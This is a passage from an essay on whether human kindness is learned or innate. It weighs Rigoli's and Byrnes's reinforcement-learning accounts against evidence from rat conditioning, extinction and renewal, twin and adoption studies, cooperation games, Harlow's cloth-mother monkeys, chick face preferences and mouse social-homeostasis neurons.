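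Rigoli holds that people ordinarily acquire ends through conditioned reinforcement. A cue gains value, and that value then enters the reward function that the person uses to make plans. This is the move from V to r that Mill's theory needed. Rigoli expects the objection that stored values can't, by definition, be part of a reward function. He replies that anyone who accepts that a reward function can be learned at all must accept something like this. His main evidence is experiments in which rats kept working for a cue after the food it signalled had been made sickening. But he accepts that acquired incentives stop motivating an animal if it meets them often enough without any innate reward. So on his account, a person can pursue an acquired end for its own sake, but the end may still need innate rewards to remain motivating.

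He suggests that evolution favoured acquired ends because they make planning easier. A chess player can't work out every line of play to the end, and a hunter can't trace every choice through to the next meal. If money leads to food in most situations, it is simpler to want money than to work out each time what it will buy. The same reasoning could apply to having friends or being someone others trust.

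Rigoli's more unusual proposal is imitative incentive learning, in which a person sees what someone else is trying to get and starts to want it too. Albert Bandura and colleagues showed in 1961 that children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more aggressive towards the doll later, although nobody had rewarded the adult. Rigoli suggests that the children may have adopted the adult's goal of damaging the doll. He thinks neither automatic copying of movements nor a wish to bond with the adult explains why children imitate when they are alone and find their own ways to reach the adult's goal.

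Most of the evidence he reviews has other explanations. Henk Aarts and colleagues found in 2004 that people who read about someone trying to earn money then tried harder to get money themselves, but only if they already cared about money. This suggests that reading about a goal can activate one people already have, but not that it can create a new one. Mona Garvert and colleagues had people choose between small early rewards and larger late ones, first for themselves and then for a partner whose preferences they learned from feedback. Afterwards, their own choices moved towards the partner's. But the feedback may have felt like approval or disapproval, in which case ordinary reward could explain the change.

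In the best study, Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek (2008) gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs didn't improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children did to earn them. Afterwards, discs improved the watching children's performance on another task. No child had ever exchanged a disc for food or anything else they liked, so Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end in themselves.

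That conclusion is a little too strong. A four-year-old who sees other children being given discs might guess that discs are good for something, and so want one only as a means. Or the child might want one so as not to be left out, and that wish may come from a social reward. Rigoli also lists as an open question whether ends acquired this way fade when the child stops seeing others pursue them.

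If imitative incentive learning exists, it offers a way to learn kindness that the other theories lack. The girl sees her mother go to her crying brother again and again, works out that her mother wants him to feel better, and comes to want the same. Nobody has to reward her, and she doesn't have to confuse his feelings with her own. But she would adopt a cruel parent's ends just as readily, and Bandura's experiment looks like a case of cruelty learned this way. Imitation also can't explain how the first kind person became kind, since there was nobody to copy. Rigoli thinks evolution may have favoured this kind of learning because people who share ends find it easier to cooperate. A disposition to adopt other people's ends would then be innate and social without being a social reward, so it could help explain kindness even if Byrnes were wrong about the reward function.

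### How someone might come to value being generous

Almost all research on conditioned reinforcement uses concrete cues, such as a disc that a child can see. "Being generous" is an abstract idea, and Rigoli says it isn't clear how it could become an end. He suggests that the brain generalizes from concrete cases. His example is a person who has learned to like going to religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents. The person's brain eventually identifies what these have in common, "respecting tradition", and makes that an end as well. The person then pursues it even in situations where they have never been rewarded for it. Rigoli stresses that this is untested speculation.

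The girl might arrive at generosity in the same way, after learning to like sharing her rabbit, giving up her turn on the swing and letting her brother choose the story. But "doing what Mum praises" fits all three cases just as well. The two ideas would lead her to act differently only when she can be generous in secret, and by then she has already formed one or the other. Rigoli would have to explain why people so often form the idea of generosity instead of the idea of pleasing Mum.

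Rigoli doesn't try to derive kindness from rewards like food and warmth. His imaginary traditionalist learns to like services and old-fashioned clothes through social approval, which Rigoli treats as innately rewarding. He also counts social motives in general among the innate incentives, because very young children in every culture studied help adults and seek to bond with them. So his review supports the idea that people acquire new ends, but not the idea that they could acquire kind ones without any social reward.

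### Reaching a goal as a reward

Other researchers have asked whether goals themselves could produce rewards. When programmers build a learning agent, they decide what earns it points, but nothing in nature hands out points. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield took up this problem in *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019). They suggest that animals keep track of the state they are in and the state they want to be in, along several dimensions at once, and try to reduce the distance between the two. In the simplest version:

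reward = D(before) − D(after)

Here D is the distance to the goal. If the woman wants to cover three months of her brother's rent, her first payment reduces D from 3 to 2 and gives her a reward of 1, although she is poorer and nobody has thanked her.

The genome can set the target for hunger or body temperature. The theory becomes relevant to kindness if people can also set targets for themselves, and there is some evidence that adopted goals can work like rewards. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, Samuel McDougle and colleagues (2022) told people to treat unfamiliar images as signs of success. People learned from these images much as they learn from points, and the images produced reward-like signals in brain circuits that use dopamine. Giuseppe Castegnetti and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge how useful objects would be for different goals. When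 the goal changed, areas of the prefrontal cortex usually associated with value changed how they represented an object's usefulness.

These results show that a meaningless picture can act as a reward within minutes, but not that people come to want it for its own sake. Rigoli avoids the word "goal" for this reason. Someone who follows an experimenter's instructions may only want to feel capable, avoid boredom or make a good impression, and each of these could be an innate reward.

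Using the theory to decide whether all motives rest on primary reward also raises a problem. If getting closer to any goal is innately rewarding, every motive that sets a goal rests on a primary reward, including the wish to help a stranger or to collect every stamp issued in 1937. The claim would be true, but it would no longer rule out any motive. It also wouldn't explain where the goals came from, which is most of what people want to know about kindness.

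### What Byrnes thinks keeps a desire alive

Byrnes accepts that people learn to want things for their own sake, but he disagrees with Allport about how long such desires last. He thinks a desire lasts only while it tracks a real pattern in reward. In *Social drives 1*, he says that some learning happens during one period and then stops, as when a young bird imprints on its mother, but he thinks rewards go on updating desires throughout adult life.

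Byrnes argues from an everyday example. If something you have always liked is completely unpleasant and embarrassing this time, you might try it once more, but probably not ten more times. This is convincing, but it describes a desire that leads to punishment, whereas Allport's sailor has only lost his wages. By Rescorla and Wagner's rule, with a learning rate of 0.2, an activity worth 10 that starts to bring −10 each time has a negative value after four tries. If it brings nothing instead, it is still worth about 4 by then, and its value never drops below zero. A mild attraction could therefore survive for a long time in someone who seldom acted on it, even if Byrnes is right about how desires change.

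He can explain most of Allport's other cases by pointing to rewards that Allport overlooked, such as the workman's pride. The banker's case would count against this kind of explanation only if the banker went back to sea many times, found no excitement, company or pride in it, and still longed to go again.

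## Evidence on whether learned motives last and spread

Researchers have taken rewards away from animals many times, and they have some evidence about people too, though nobody has run that test on Allport's banker.

Suppose the girl for whom sharing is worth 6, because food follows it six times in ten, starts at a school where nobody repays her. By the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the same learning rate of 0.2, ten unrepaid acts leave a value of:

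6 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

If losing the rabbit counts as −3 each time, she stops sharing well before ten unrepaid acts, because the value of sharing falls from 3 at the start to about −0.5 after four. A learner who kept track of the odds would stop nearly as soon, since with a 60% chance of repayment, five unrepaid acts in a row happen only about 1% of the time.

### Nice to people who repay

The commenter who argued with Byrnes could accept all this, because they think niceness rarely goes unrewarded for long. But a good learner will notice that being nice to some people brings more reward than being nice to others.

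Suppose the girl always gets food worth 9 when she shares with her brother and never gets anything when she shares with Tom. She learns by the full Rescorla-Wagner rule, with sharing, her brother and Tom as the cues. If all the weights start at zero, they settle at 3 for sharing, 6 for her brother and −3 for Tom. The weights add up to 9 for sharing with her brother and 0 for sharing with Tom. Sharing with a child she knows nothing about starts at 3.

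More generally, if she shares with n children until her predictions are right for all of them, the value of sharing with a stranger is:

(sum of what sharing with each child brings) / (n + 1)

If eight out of nine children repay her with food worth 9, this comes to 72/10, or 7.2. So learned niceness does spread, and a child who has mostly met people who repay her will be friendly to strangers. But she will share nothing with Tom, and with more experience she will learn to recognise other people who can't repay her. Some are very poor, and others will never know who helped them, like the woman's brother, who doesn't know who is paying his rent.

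Byrnes asked the commenter why being nice to one's parents should turn into being nice to everyone, since he called his own parents "mom and dad" but never extended this to everyone he met. The sum above gives a partial answer, since it shows the habit extending to new people at first and then lasting only where they respond well. That may explain good manners, but it doesn't explain anonymous gifts.

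All of this assumes that real animals learn and unlearn as the simple rule predicts, and in some ways they don't.

### Working for a cue after its food has gone bad

Researchers can test whether a rat wants something for its own sake by spoiling the reward it used to lead to. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) did this with sugar water in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. According to Rigoli, they first showed rats a visual cue just before giving them sugar water. They then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick, so the sugar lost its appeal. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue. The rats still pressed it, although they would have had no reason to if they had wanted the cue only as a means to sugar.

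Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, got a similar result. They paired a cue with three flavoured sugar pellets. Half of the rats then ate the pellets for ten minutes and immediately received an injection of lithium chloride. The researchers repeated this until the rats refused the pellets, which took two or three sessions. The other rats had the same injections on different days from the pellets. For the test, the researchers removed the food cup and gave the rats two things to press or pull. One turned on the food cue for a second, and the other a control cue.

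The rats worked harder for the food cue than for the other cue, and those that had lost their taste for the pellets worked about as hard for it as the rest. But the paper lists only 11 rats for this test, and the difference between the two cues was barely significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of putting rats off the pellets.

Burke and colleagues also made a cue that signalled a particular flavour but not a better reward. They first taught rats that one cue meant, for example, a grape pellet. They then showed that cue together with a new one and gave a banana pellet, which rats like equally well. The first cue already predicted something that good, so the new cue should have gained little general value, but the rats could still learn from it to expect banana. They worked for the new cue too, so rats will work both for a cue that simply seems good and for one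 that brings a specific food to mind.

Other responses depend more on the food. Holland found that even after long training, rats responded less to a food signal once the food had made them sick. But *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* reports that rats that could choose between saccharin and cocaine still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever after saccharin had made them sick, though their saccharin intake had fallen from about 27 millilitres to about 4. Neither lever delivered anything in this test, and most of the extra presses on the saccharin lever came in the first minute.

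Robert Rescorla taught rats that a visual cue came before food, and then, without giving any food, that a tone came before the visual cue. When he spoiled the food, the rats stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the tone had become good in itself, and that values further removed from an innate reward depend on it less. If the girl followed this pattern, a bad batch of biscuits might put her off her mother's smile but not off sharing, which had led to the smile. Rigoli adds that nobody has yet tested whether rats would work to hear the tone after the food is spoiled.

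These experiments are good evidence about what an animal is trying to get. The rats in Parkinson's experiment, for example, weren't pressing the lever to get sugar. But the experiments are much weaker evidence about whether a motive can last without reward, because a temporal-difference learner would behave the same way for a while. Spoiling the food somewhere else doesn't change the cue's stored value until the animal meets the cue again. To test whether the motive lasts, researchers have to let the animal keep getting the cue without any other reward.

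### Extinction doesn't erase the original learning

When they do that, the animal usually gives up. This is extinction, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule treats it as unlearning, so the value of 6 really does shrink to 0.64. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this treatment of extinction the rule's main weakness and says it is widely accepted to be wrong.

In his 2002 review, *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, Mark Bouton argues that during extinction, when food stops following a signal, an animal learns something new and keeps the old lesson too. The signal then has two meanings, like an ambiguous word, one that food will follow and one that it won't. The old response can return after a delay (spontaneous recovery), after the animal gets food without the signal (reinstatement), or after it goes back to the place where it first learned the response (renewal).

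Bouton and Peck demonstrated renewal with food. *SSCC TD*, a paper about simulating such results, describes their experiment. Rats heard a tone followed by food 40 times in one chamber, then heard the tone 28 times without food, some rats in the same chamber and others in a different one. The rats that had stopped responding in the second chamber started again when they returned to the first. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* reports that researchers have found renewal in people, rodents and pigeons, with both rewards and punishments.

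A small change to the girl's example produces something similar. Suppose the new school counts as a cue, with a value of 0 at first, and sharing carries the whole value of 6. Under the full rule, each time she shares at school and gets nothing back, the values of sharing and the school fall by the same amount. After ten acts, sharing is worth about 3 and the school about −3. The two cancel out at school, so she has no wish to share there, but at home sharing is still worth 3 to her. As *SSCC TD* points out, adding up cues like this doesn't explain every case of renewal. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* proposes that the negative value of a place also fades with time, which would explain why a response can return after a wait alone.

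Renewal has limits. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* tested rats that had learned to expect alcohol or sugar in one place and then stopped responding in another. They responded again when they went back to the first place, but only some did in a third, new place. When rats had learned and extinguished the response in the same place, moving them elsewhere didn't bring it back. If people are like these rats, a man who learned to be helpful at his parents' home and gave it up at a thankless job might be helpful again when he visits them, but he would be less likely to start again in a new town.

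This research means that the decay from 6 to 0.64 is a fair guide to what the girl does at school, but not to what remains in her memory. It also isn't enough to support Allport's view. A liking that returns in the old surroundings has survived, but it still faded where nothing supported it, and it would presumably fade again unless the rewards returned too.

### Why avoidance can last

Motives learned from punishment can last longer than those learned from reward, because an animal that avoids a punishment doesn't find out when it has stopped. Suppose a rat jumps over a barrier whenever it hears a tone that used to come before a shock. If it always jumps in time, its experience is the same whether or not the experimenter has disconnected the shocker, and it would have to stay put to find out. People with a phobia of spiders likewise avoid the experience that could reduce their fear, which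 is why therapists expose them to spiders until the fear diminishes.

Kindness could last in this way too. Suppose the girl's parents used to scold her for refusing to share, so that refusing has a learned value of −10. Sharing has a value of −3, so she shares. Her parents later stop scolding, but she never refuses and so never finds out. If she refused every time, she would come to prefer refusing after six refusals, when its value would have risen to about −2.6. If she refuses by accident one time in 20, those six refusals take about 120 occasions.

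Byrnes has an answer to this. *Heritability* distinguishes possibilities that a person may never come across, such as needlework or life in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana, from those that everyone tries, such as dishonesty, vanity and antisocial behaviour. By adulthood, he says, people have had some 200,000 hours to try such things and see whether they like them. He told the commenter much the same about selfishness, which must have crossed everybody's mind.

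This seems right for small acts of selfishness. Most people have kept the last biscuit and seen that nothing terrible happened. They have much less experience of abandoning a sick friend or stealing from a brother, so a fear of doing these things could go untested for life. But if someone feels guilty every time she is selfish, the punishment hasn't stopped, and she isn't an example of a motive outlasting its reward. The question would then be whether guilt itself depends on an innate social reward.

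### Learning all the time, or learning and getting stuck

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes describes two views of how people grow up. In the first, children learn patterns of thought and behaviour and keep them for life, whatever happens. In the second, people never stop learning, and they settle into whatever suits their innate rewards at the time, first with their parents, then among friends, and later as adults. He thinks the second view is mostly correct.

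Besides taking up driving, he says, he dropped his childhood bedtime, hobbies, religious practices, political beliefs and values when his situation changed. As an example of change across a society, he writes that nearly everyone in the United States once opposed gay marriage and almost nobody does now. This exaggerates the change, since a large minority of Americans still oppose it. Part of the shift also came from younger people replacing older ones. His example of adults who took up mobile phones is better, because the same people changed their habits.

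Byrnes accepts that learned patterns can, in principle, get stuck. But he thinks a long life involves a lot of "shaking the jar", as people move house, change jobs and fall in love. These changes lead them to try other ways of behaving, including some that their families had hidden from them or made unappealing. He allows exceptions, such as regional accents and some phobias, which last from childhood.

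A commenter under the post was less sure that people explore so widely. Early learning affects later experiences, and the range of possible experiences is so large that a person who could in principle end up anywhere might need more than a lifetime to get there. This worry is reasonable for unusual ways of life, but it applies less to kindness and unkindness, which people encounter almost everywhere.

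The commenter who argued with Byrnes held that niceness continues to be rewarded, and continuous learning is compatible with that view. It rules out only the idea that children learn to be kind while they depend on their parents and then stay kind without further reward.

### Twins and adopted children

Byrnes's main evidence comes from studies of twins and adopted children. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins correlate r₁ on some trait and fraternal twins correlate r₂, the simplest model divides the differences between people into three parts:

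- genes: 2 × (r₁ − r₂)
- growing up in the same family: 2 × r₂ − r₁
- everything else, including luck and errors of measurement: 1 − r₁

If the correlations are 0.5 and 0.25, genes account for half of the differences, family for none, and everything else for the other half. Byrnes says studies of adults in developed countries find roughly this split for many traits.

The twin model can underestimate the effect of family when genes work in combination. Fraternal twins share half of their genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of genes, so they can be much less alike than the model predicts. If pairs of genes accounted for 20% of the differences and family for 10%, the estimated effect of family would be zero. Byrnes therefore relies more on adoption studies, which don't have this problem. These studies also tend to find that unrelated adults who grew up in the same home have personalities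 hardly more alike than those of strangers.

Parents affect their children while they live together, but in most of the traits that researchers measure, this effect later fades. This counts against the idea that people permanently keep whatever motives their parents rewarded. Some parents encourage sharing much more than others do, and if such training lasted, adopted children raised in the same home should grow up to be similarly generous.

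Byrnes doesn't think parents have much control over a child's rewards. In his comparison, a child who enjoys defiant thoughts may have 3,000 a day, and each brings its reward at exactly the right moment. Praise comes a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and the child may not even like it. He made these numbers up, but the comparison is fair. Parental training could disappear in adulthood partly because it was never very strong.

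Some family effects do last. Byrnes cites research that found the childhood home has a strong effect on people's political party and religious affiliation, but not on how liberal or conservative they are. A 2020 adoption study by Anderson and colleagues found that family matters about as much as genes for whether someone goes to college. Byrnes finds this easy to explain, since most people decide about college while still living with their parents, who may be paying.

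Crime is more closely related to kindness. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, a commenter cited a study of property, violent and drug offences between childhood and the age of 20, in which shared environment accounted for 26% of the differences in offending. Byrnes replied that such a figure partly measures what people did while they were still living at home. The commenter rightly thought it would be odd if a criminal adolescence had no effect on the adult, but the figure doesn't show how much of the family's influence lasts into adulthood.

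The same commenter suggested that parents might have large effects that differ from child to child. A parent who pushes her children to socialise might help one and overwhelm another, and a twin study would count this under "everything else". Some evidence suggests that parents treat siblings less equally than they think. Parents' reports of how they treat two siblings correlate at about 0.7, but the children's reports correlate at about 0.25 and observers' ratings at about 0.2. Byrnes answered that a parent who is good for one child should be better than average for the others too. He also cited a 2000 review by Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron, in which measured differences in how parents treated siblings had no effect distinguishable from zero.

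Twin and adoption studies explain only differences between people, which is their most important limit for the question about kindness. Nearly every family feeds its children, comforts them and objects when they snatch toys. If this is what makes people kind, it makes nearly everyone kind, and a twin study will attribute none of the differences in kindness to it. Byrnes similarly notes that genes give people two arms but explain few of the differences in how many arms people have, because most of those differences come from accidents. He also accepts that severe neglect may have lifelong effects, which adoption studies of ordinary middle-class homes would miss.

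Genetic influence on personality doesn't have to work through innate rewards either, though Byrnes thinks it largely does. A commenter pointed out that someone born small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and could become anxious through ordinary learning. Similarly, someone born with a charming face might find that being nice brings her more in return.

### Adults who keep their values

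Rigoli cites a large body of research suggesting that people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them as adults, unless something radical happens to them. These values seem to last even though lifelong learning might be expected to change them a good deal. He thinks acquired ends may therefore be hard to lose in adulthood.

That is one explanation, but a value can also last because its rewards stay the same. If honesty keeps being rewarded, or if lying keeps making someone feel ashamed, continuous learning will leave that person as honest as before. Stable innate differences between people would also keep their values stable. And if adults had just kept the values their parents taught them, people who grew up in the same home should share more than a political party and a religion. The exception for radical life changes fits Byrnes's view slightly better,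 because rewards change most then. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to follow people whose kindness was no longer rewarded but whose lives had otherwise changed little.

### Games that teach cooperation

Laboratory games come closer to that, on a much smaller scale. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Repeating the game can make cooperation more profitable. Suppose each round pays 3 to each player if both cooperate, 1 to each if both defect, and 5 to someone who defects against a cooperator. Your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for good. After each round, the chance of another is p. Always cooperating then earns you 3/(1 − p) on average, and always defecting earns 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating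 earns more when p is above a half. For example, when p is 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14, but when p is 0.1, cooperating earns about 3.3 and defecting about 5.1.

In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand had some people play repeated games in which cooperation was a good strategy, and others play games in which it wasn't. Everyone then played one-shot games, including one in which a player decides how much money to give to someone who can't respond. People who had played the games that favored cooperation gave more, even though giving no longer earned them anything.

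Peysakhovich and Rand think that people turn behaviour that usually benefits them into a norm, then follow it even when it doesn't. In a later experiment consistent with this view, people who had played under a central authority that punished selfishness went on to give more than people who had played without one, but the authority didn't directly make them more willing to punish others.

So a habit of cooperation can spread to a situation that doesn't reward it, as it must if kindness is learned. But the giving came soon after the training, so it doesn't show that the habit lasts. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, someone who had learned to value cooperation would also make a few unrewarded gifts before stopping. The players were also adults who already had social motives. Byrnes could argue that an hour of good treatment led them to see the other players as friends, and that an innate circuit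 then made giving pleasant.

Another group of researchers studied what happens when generosity keeps going unrewarded. They invited people to the laboratory twice to decide how much money to share with anonymous strangers, who could neither repay them nor damage their reputation. The researchers predicted that people would arrive with generous habits from daily life and lose some of them as they got used to the setting. Experience of anonymous sharing did reduce intuitive cooperation. This looks like extinction, but it also resembles what the girl learns when she finds that sharing isn't worth much if her mother isn't watching.

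In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak tested the idea that cooperation has become automatic for many people, who turn selfish only when they stop to think. They reported that people gave more to a shared fund when they had to decide quickly. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of these experiments and found no overall difference between people who had to decide quickly and people who had to wait. Many of those under time pressure had answered too late. The difference reappeared when the researchers left out people who had broken the timing rules, but that comparison isn't fair, because people who manage to answer quickly may differ from those who don't.

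A failure of this kind weakens the case that the extra giving in *Habits of Virtue* came from habit rather than from a quick, sensible guess about what the other people in the room expected. It doesn't show that people have no learned habits of cooperation. According to the theory, quick decisions reflect whatever has benefited a person in daily life, so people who live among cheats should be selfish whether they decide quickly or slowly.

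## Evidence on whether the wish for company is innate

The adults who played these games had spent decades among other people, so their behaviour can't show whether anyone is born with a social reward. Newborn animals and animals that researchers have kept alone provide better evidence. Most of this evidence is about affiliation, the wish for company.

### Wire mothers and cloth mothers

In the 1950s most psychologists thought that babies come to love their mothers because mothers feed them. Harry Harlow describes in *The Nature of Love* (1958) how he came to doubt this. He had separated more than 60 monkeys from their mothers within 12 hours of birth and raised them on bottles. The infants clung to the gauze pads on their cage floors and threw violent tantrums when someone took the pads away to replace them with fresh ones.

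Harlow then gave each of eight newborn monkeys two artificial mothers. One had a wooden body covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other had a body of bare wire mesh. Both gave off heat. For four of the monkeys only the cloth mother gave milk, and for the other four only the wire mother did.

The monkeys spent about 18 hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one, and it made almost no difference which one supplied the milk. This pattern lasted for all 165 days of the experiment. If feeding creates attachment, each feed should have made the wire mother more attractive to the monkeys that fed from it. Instead, as these monkeys got older, they spent less time on it and more on the cloth mother.

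Harlow also frightened the monkeys with a mechanical teddy bear that marched towards them beating a drum (*Love in Infant Monkeys*, 1959). They overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, even if they had always fed from the wire one. In an unfamiliar room, they showed about half as much distress when the cloth mother was there.

These results refute the claim that monkeys become attached to their mothers mainly through feeding. They don't refute the broader claim that monkeys become attached through some non-social reward, because soft touch could be that reward, and cloth provides it without another monkey. After the first two weeks the cage floor was bare, so the cloth mother was also the softest place left to rest. Gewirtz might have said that it relieved the discomfort caused by the rest of the cage.

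Softness alone wasn't enough, though. The unfamiliar room always contained a cloth diaper, which monkeys without their mother often clutched, but it never calmed them. When Harlow put the mother under a clear plastic box, the monkeys were upset at first but soon played around the box almost as calmly as if they could touch her. They had apparently learned to find this particular object reassuring.

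One monkey was born a month early, before Harlow had made a proper face for its artificial mother, so the mother's head was a plain wooden ball. After 180 days with this mother, the monkey got two cloth mothers with painted faces. It turned their heads around until it could see only the blank backs, and did so again whenever the researchers turned them forward. Experience had given the monkey a liking for a blank head that was stronger than any liking for faces it was born with.

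Harlow thought the attachment lasted too long to have been learned. He argued that cues associated with food lose their appeal fairly quickly once the food stops, but his monkeys still rushed to the cloth mother six months after he had taken her away. The comparison isn't fair, because the monkeys could touch her in most of the tests, so if soft touch was the reward, it had become rare but hadn't stopped.

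### Monkeys who got a mother late

Four other monkeys grew up without any artificial mother until they were 250 days old. When Harlow attached a cloth mother and a wire mother to their cages, the monkeys screamed and tried to escape for between 12 and 48 hours. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother, although it had never fed them and they ate solid food. About two months later, its presence in the unfamiliar room halved their distress, as it did for monkeys who had grown up with a cloth mother.

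The late-adopted monkeys still differed from the others. They walked up to the cloth mother instead of rushing to clutch her, and they spent only half as long on her. Harlow suspected that the missing early experience was responsible, but he noted that these monkeys were about three months older than the others had been when they lost their mothers, which might instead explain why they clung less.

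The monkeys' initial fear of a mother gives the learned view some support, since they had no experience of one. But within days the fear turned into affection, and milk played no part in the change. The simplest explanation is that the reward for soft touch still worked after eight months of disuse, but the monkeys had missed months of learning what to expect from a mother. The experiment can't show how much early deprivation matters, because it used only four monkeys, and they could see and hear others in nearby cages.

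Evidence that older infants find their own mothers rewarding is harder to use. Suppose a seven-month-old learns to watch for a signal because it brings up a video of her mother. Her mother has fed her many times by then, so the view that the wish for company is learned predicts this result. But Bowlby's theory predicts it too, since he also thought babies have to learn who their caregiver is. To test between the two views, researchers need animals with almost no experience.

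### What chicks and newborns prefer

Lorenz's goslings formed attachments within about 36 hours of hatching, and according to *Attraction to Motion* (2005), some followed his boots. This process, called imprinting, needs only exposure. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* contrasts it with learning by association, which usually takes a lot of training.

Chicks also have preferences before they imprint on anything. Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them patterns of moving dots. Their paper *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005) reports that the chicks preferred to approach dots that moved like a walking animal, and that dots moving like a cat attracted them as much as dots moving like a hen.

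In other experiments, chicks chose between a stuffed hen and a red box. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) lists seven earlier papers that found some form of preference for the hen. One of them, from 1988, found that the hen's head alone attracted chicks about as much as the whole bird, and that a stuffed duck or polecat worked just as well. Another found that chicks who had imprinted on the red box still preferred the hen a day later. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* (Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara, 2019) confirmed the preference for the hen and showed that chicks also prefer a stuffed chick to a scrambled one. Many of these papers share authors, so they aren't fully independent, but the effect has held up for more than thirty years.

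In one experiment, the preference emerged only two to five hours after the chicks had moved about, been handled or heard a hen's calls. So an innate preference may need some experience to bring it out, even if that experience doesn't include seeing a hen.

Human babies can't be kept in the dark before a test, so they have usually seen several hours of faces by then. Rosa Salva and colleagues therefore tested chicks and human babies with the same two images, a human face and visual noise that matched its colours and its mix of coarse and fine detail. The chicks, which had never seen a face, walked towards the face and stayed near it. The babies looked at the face for longer than the noise.

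Babies show a modest preference for looking at faces. In *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026) showed 130 newborns, on average 33 hours old, a video of a smiling woman next to one of swinging metal balls. The babies spent 54.75% of their looking time on the face. Girls spent 58.5% and boys 51.2%, and when the researchers compared seconds of looking rather than percentages, the boys showed no reliable preference. The preference may not last. According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, most studies using still images find no preference for faces between one and three months of age, although it returns soon afterwards.

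Smiles matter more for the dispute about kindness, because both sides mention them more often than any other social reward. In *Dynamic facial expressions of emotions are discriminated at birth*, newborns looked at a happy face for about 69 seconds and a disgusted one for about 79, but the difference wasn't reliable. Other researchers have reported that newborns prefer happy faces. It is therefore plausible, but not well established, that smiles are rewarding from birth.

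### From noticing a face to wanting company

Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, describe some of the best evidence for an innate face detector. In chicks that had never seen a face, they found neurons that responded strongly to three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a beak, and much less when the pattern was upside down or lopsided. This supports the part of Byrnes's theory that relies on innate detectors.

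Research on monkeys is less consistent. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that saw no faces for several months after birth and still preferred faces to objects. But Kobylkov and Vallortigara also discuss an experiment in which monkeys raised without seeing faces showed no interest in them. They suggest that the long deprivation may have disrupted normal development. That could be right, but then either result would be compatible with an innate face detector, which makes the theory harder to test.

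An innate ability to detect faces, even a perfect one, wouldn't show that an animal wants company. Newly hatched tortoises also prefer face-like patterns, and tortoises live mostly alone. A face can also signal danger. *Origins of Knowledge* notes that eye-like patterns can make chickens freeze, as they do in front of a predator. A chick that walks up to a stuffed hen is better evidence of a wish for company than a baby who looks at a photograph, because the chick chooses to get closer. But researchers have to deprive animals of company to find out whether they need it.

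### A hunger for company

An animal that has gone without food will eat more than usual when it gets the chance, and then stop. Some researchers think the brain keeps track of company in a similar way, which they call social homeostasis. As a simple model, suppose that a mouse's need for company runs from 0 to 1, and that each day alone closes half of the remaining gap:

need(next day) = need + 0.5 × (1 − need)

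The need for company is 0.5 after one day alone, 0.75 after two and about 0.97 after five, when it has almost stopped growing. If company is rewarding in proportion to the need it removes, it is nearly twice as rewarding after five days as after one.

This differs from what a simple theory of learned value predicts. Suppose a mouse has come to like its sisters because they were there when it was fed. While it is alone, it has no contact with them that could change their stored value. If it also has plenty to eat, it has no obvious reason to want them more after days alone than it did at first.

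In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. In all six strains tested, mice that had been alone longer spent more time interacting, up to a limit at about five days. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. The isolated mice weren't more anxious or more interested in objects.

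Liu and colleagues then recorded the activity of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. Some neurons were active while a mouse was alone and quickly went quiet when another mouse arrived. Others did the opposite. Neither hunger nor physical restraint activated these "isolation" and "reunion" neurons.

The researchers altered the neurons so that light could turn them on or off. When they turned on the isolation neurons of mice that already had company, the mice sought more of it. Turning these neurons on before a meeting made the mice interact more during it, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. The mice avoided the chamber where they had been stimulated, which suggests that the activity feels bad. Turning the neurons off reduced the rebound in social interaction after isolation.

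Turning on the reunion neurons made isolated mice less eager for contact, as if they had already had some, and the mice preferred the chamber where the neurons were turned on. Turning the neurons off did not make the rebound stronger, although that was the expected result. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method may have missed some of the neurons, or that the brain may have other ways of registering that the mouse has had enough company.

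This is close to what Byrnes would expect of an innate drive for company. The mice were adults that had grown up with their sisters, so the experiment doesn't rule out learning. But the two groups of neurons have different genetic markers, and Liu and colleagues found similar effects in two strains. If mice merely learned that company is good, that knowledge would be unlikely to end up in the same type of hypothalamic cell each time.

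### Cloth again

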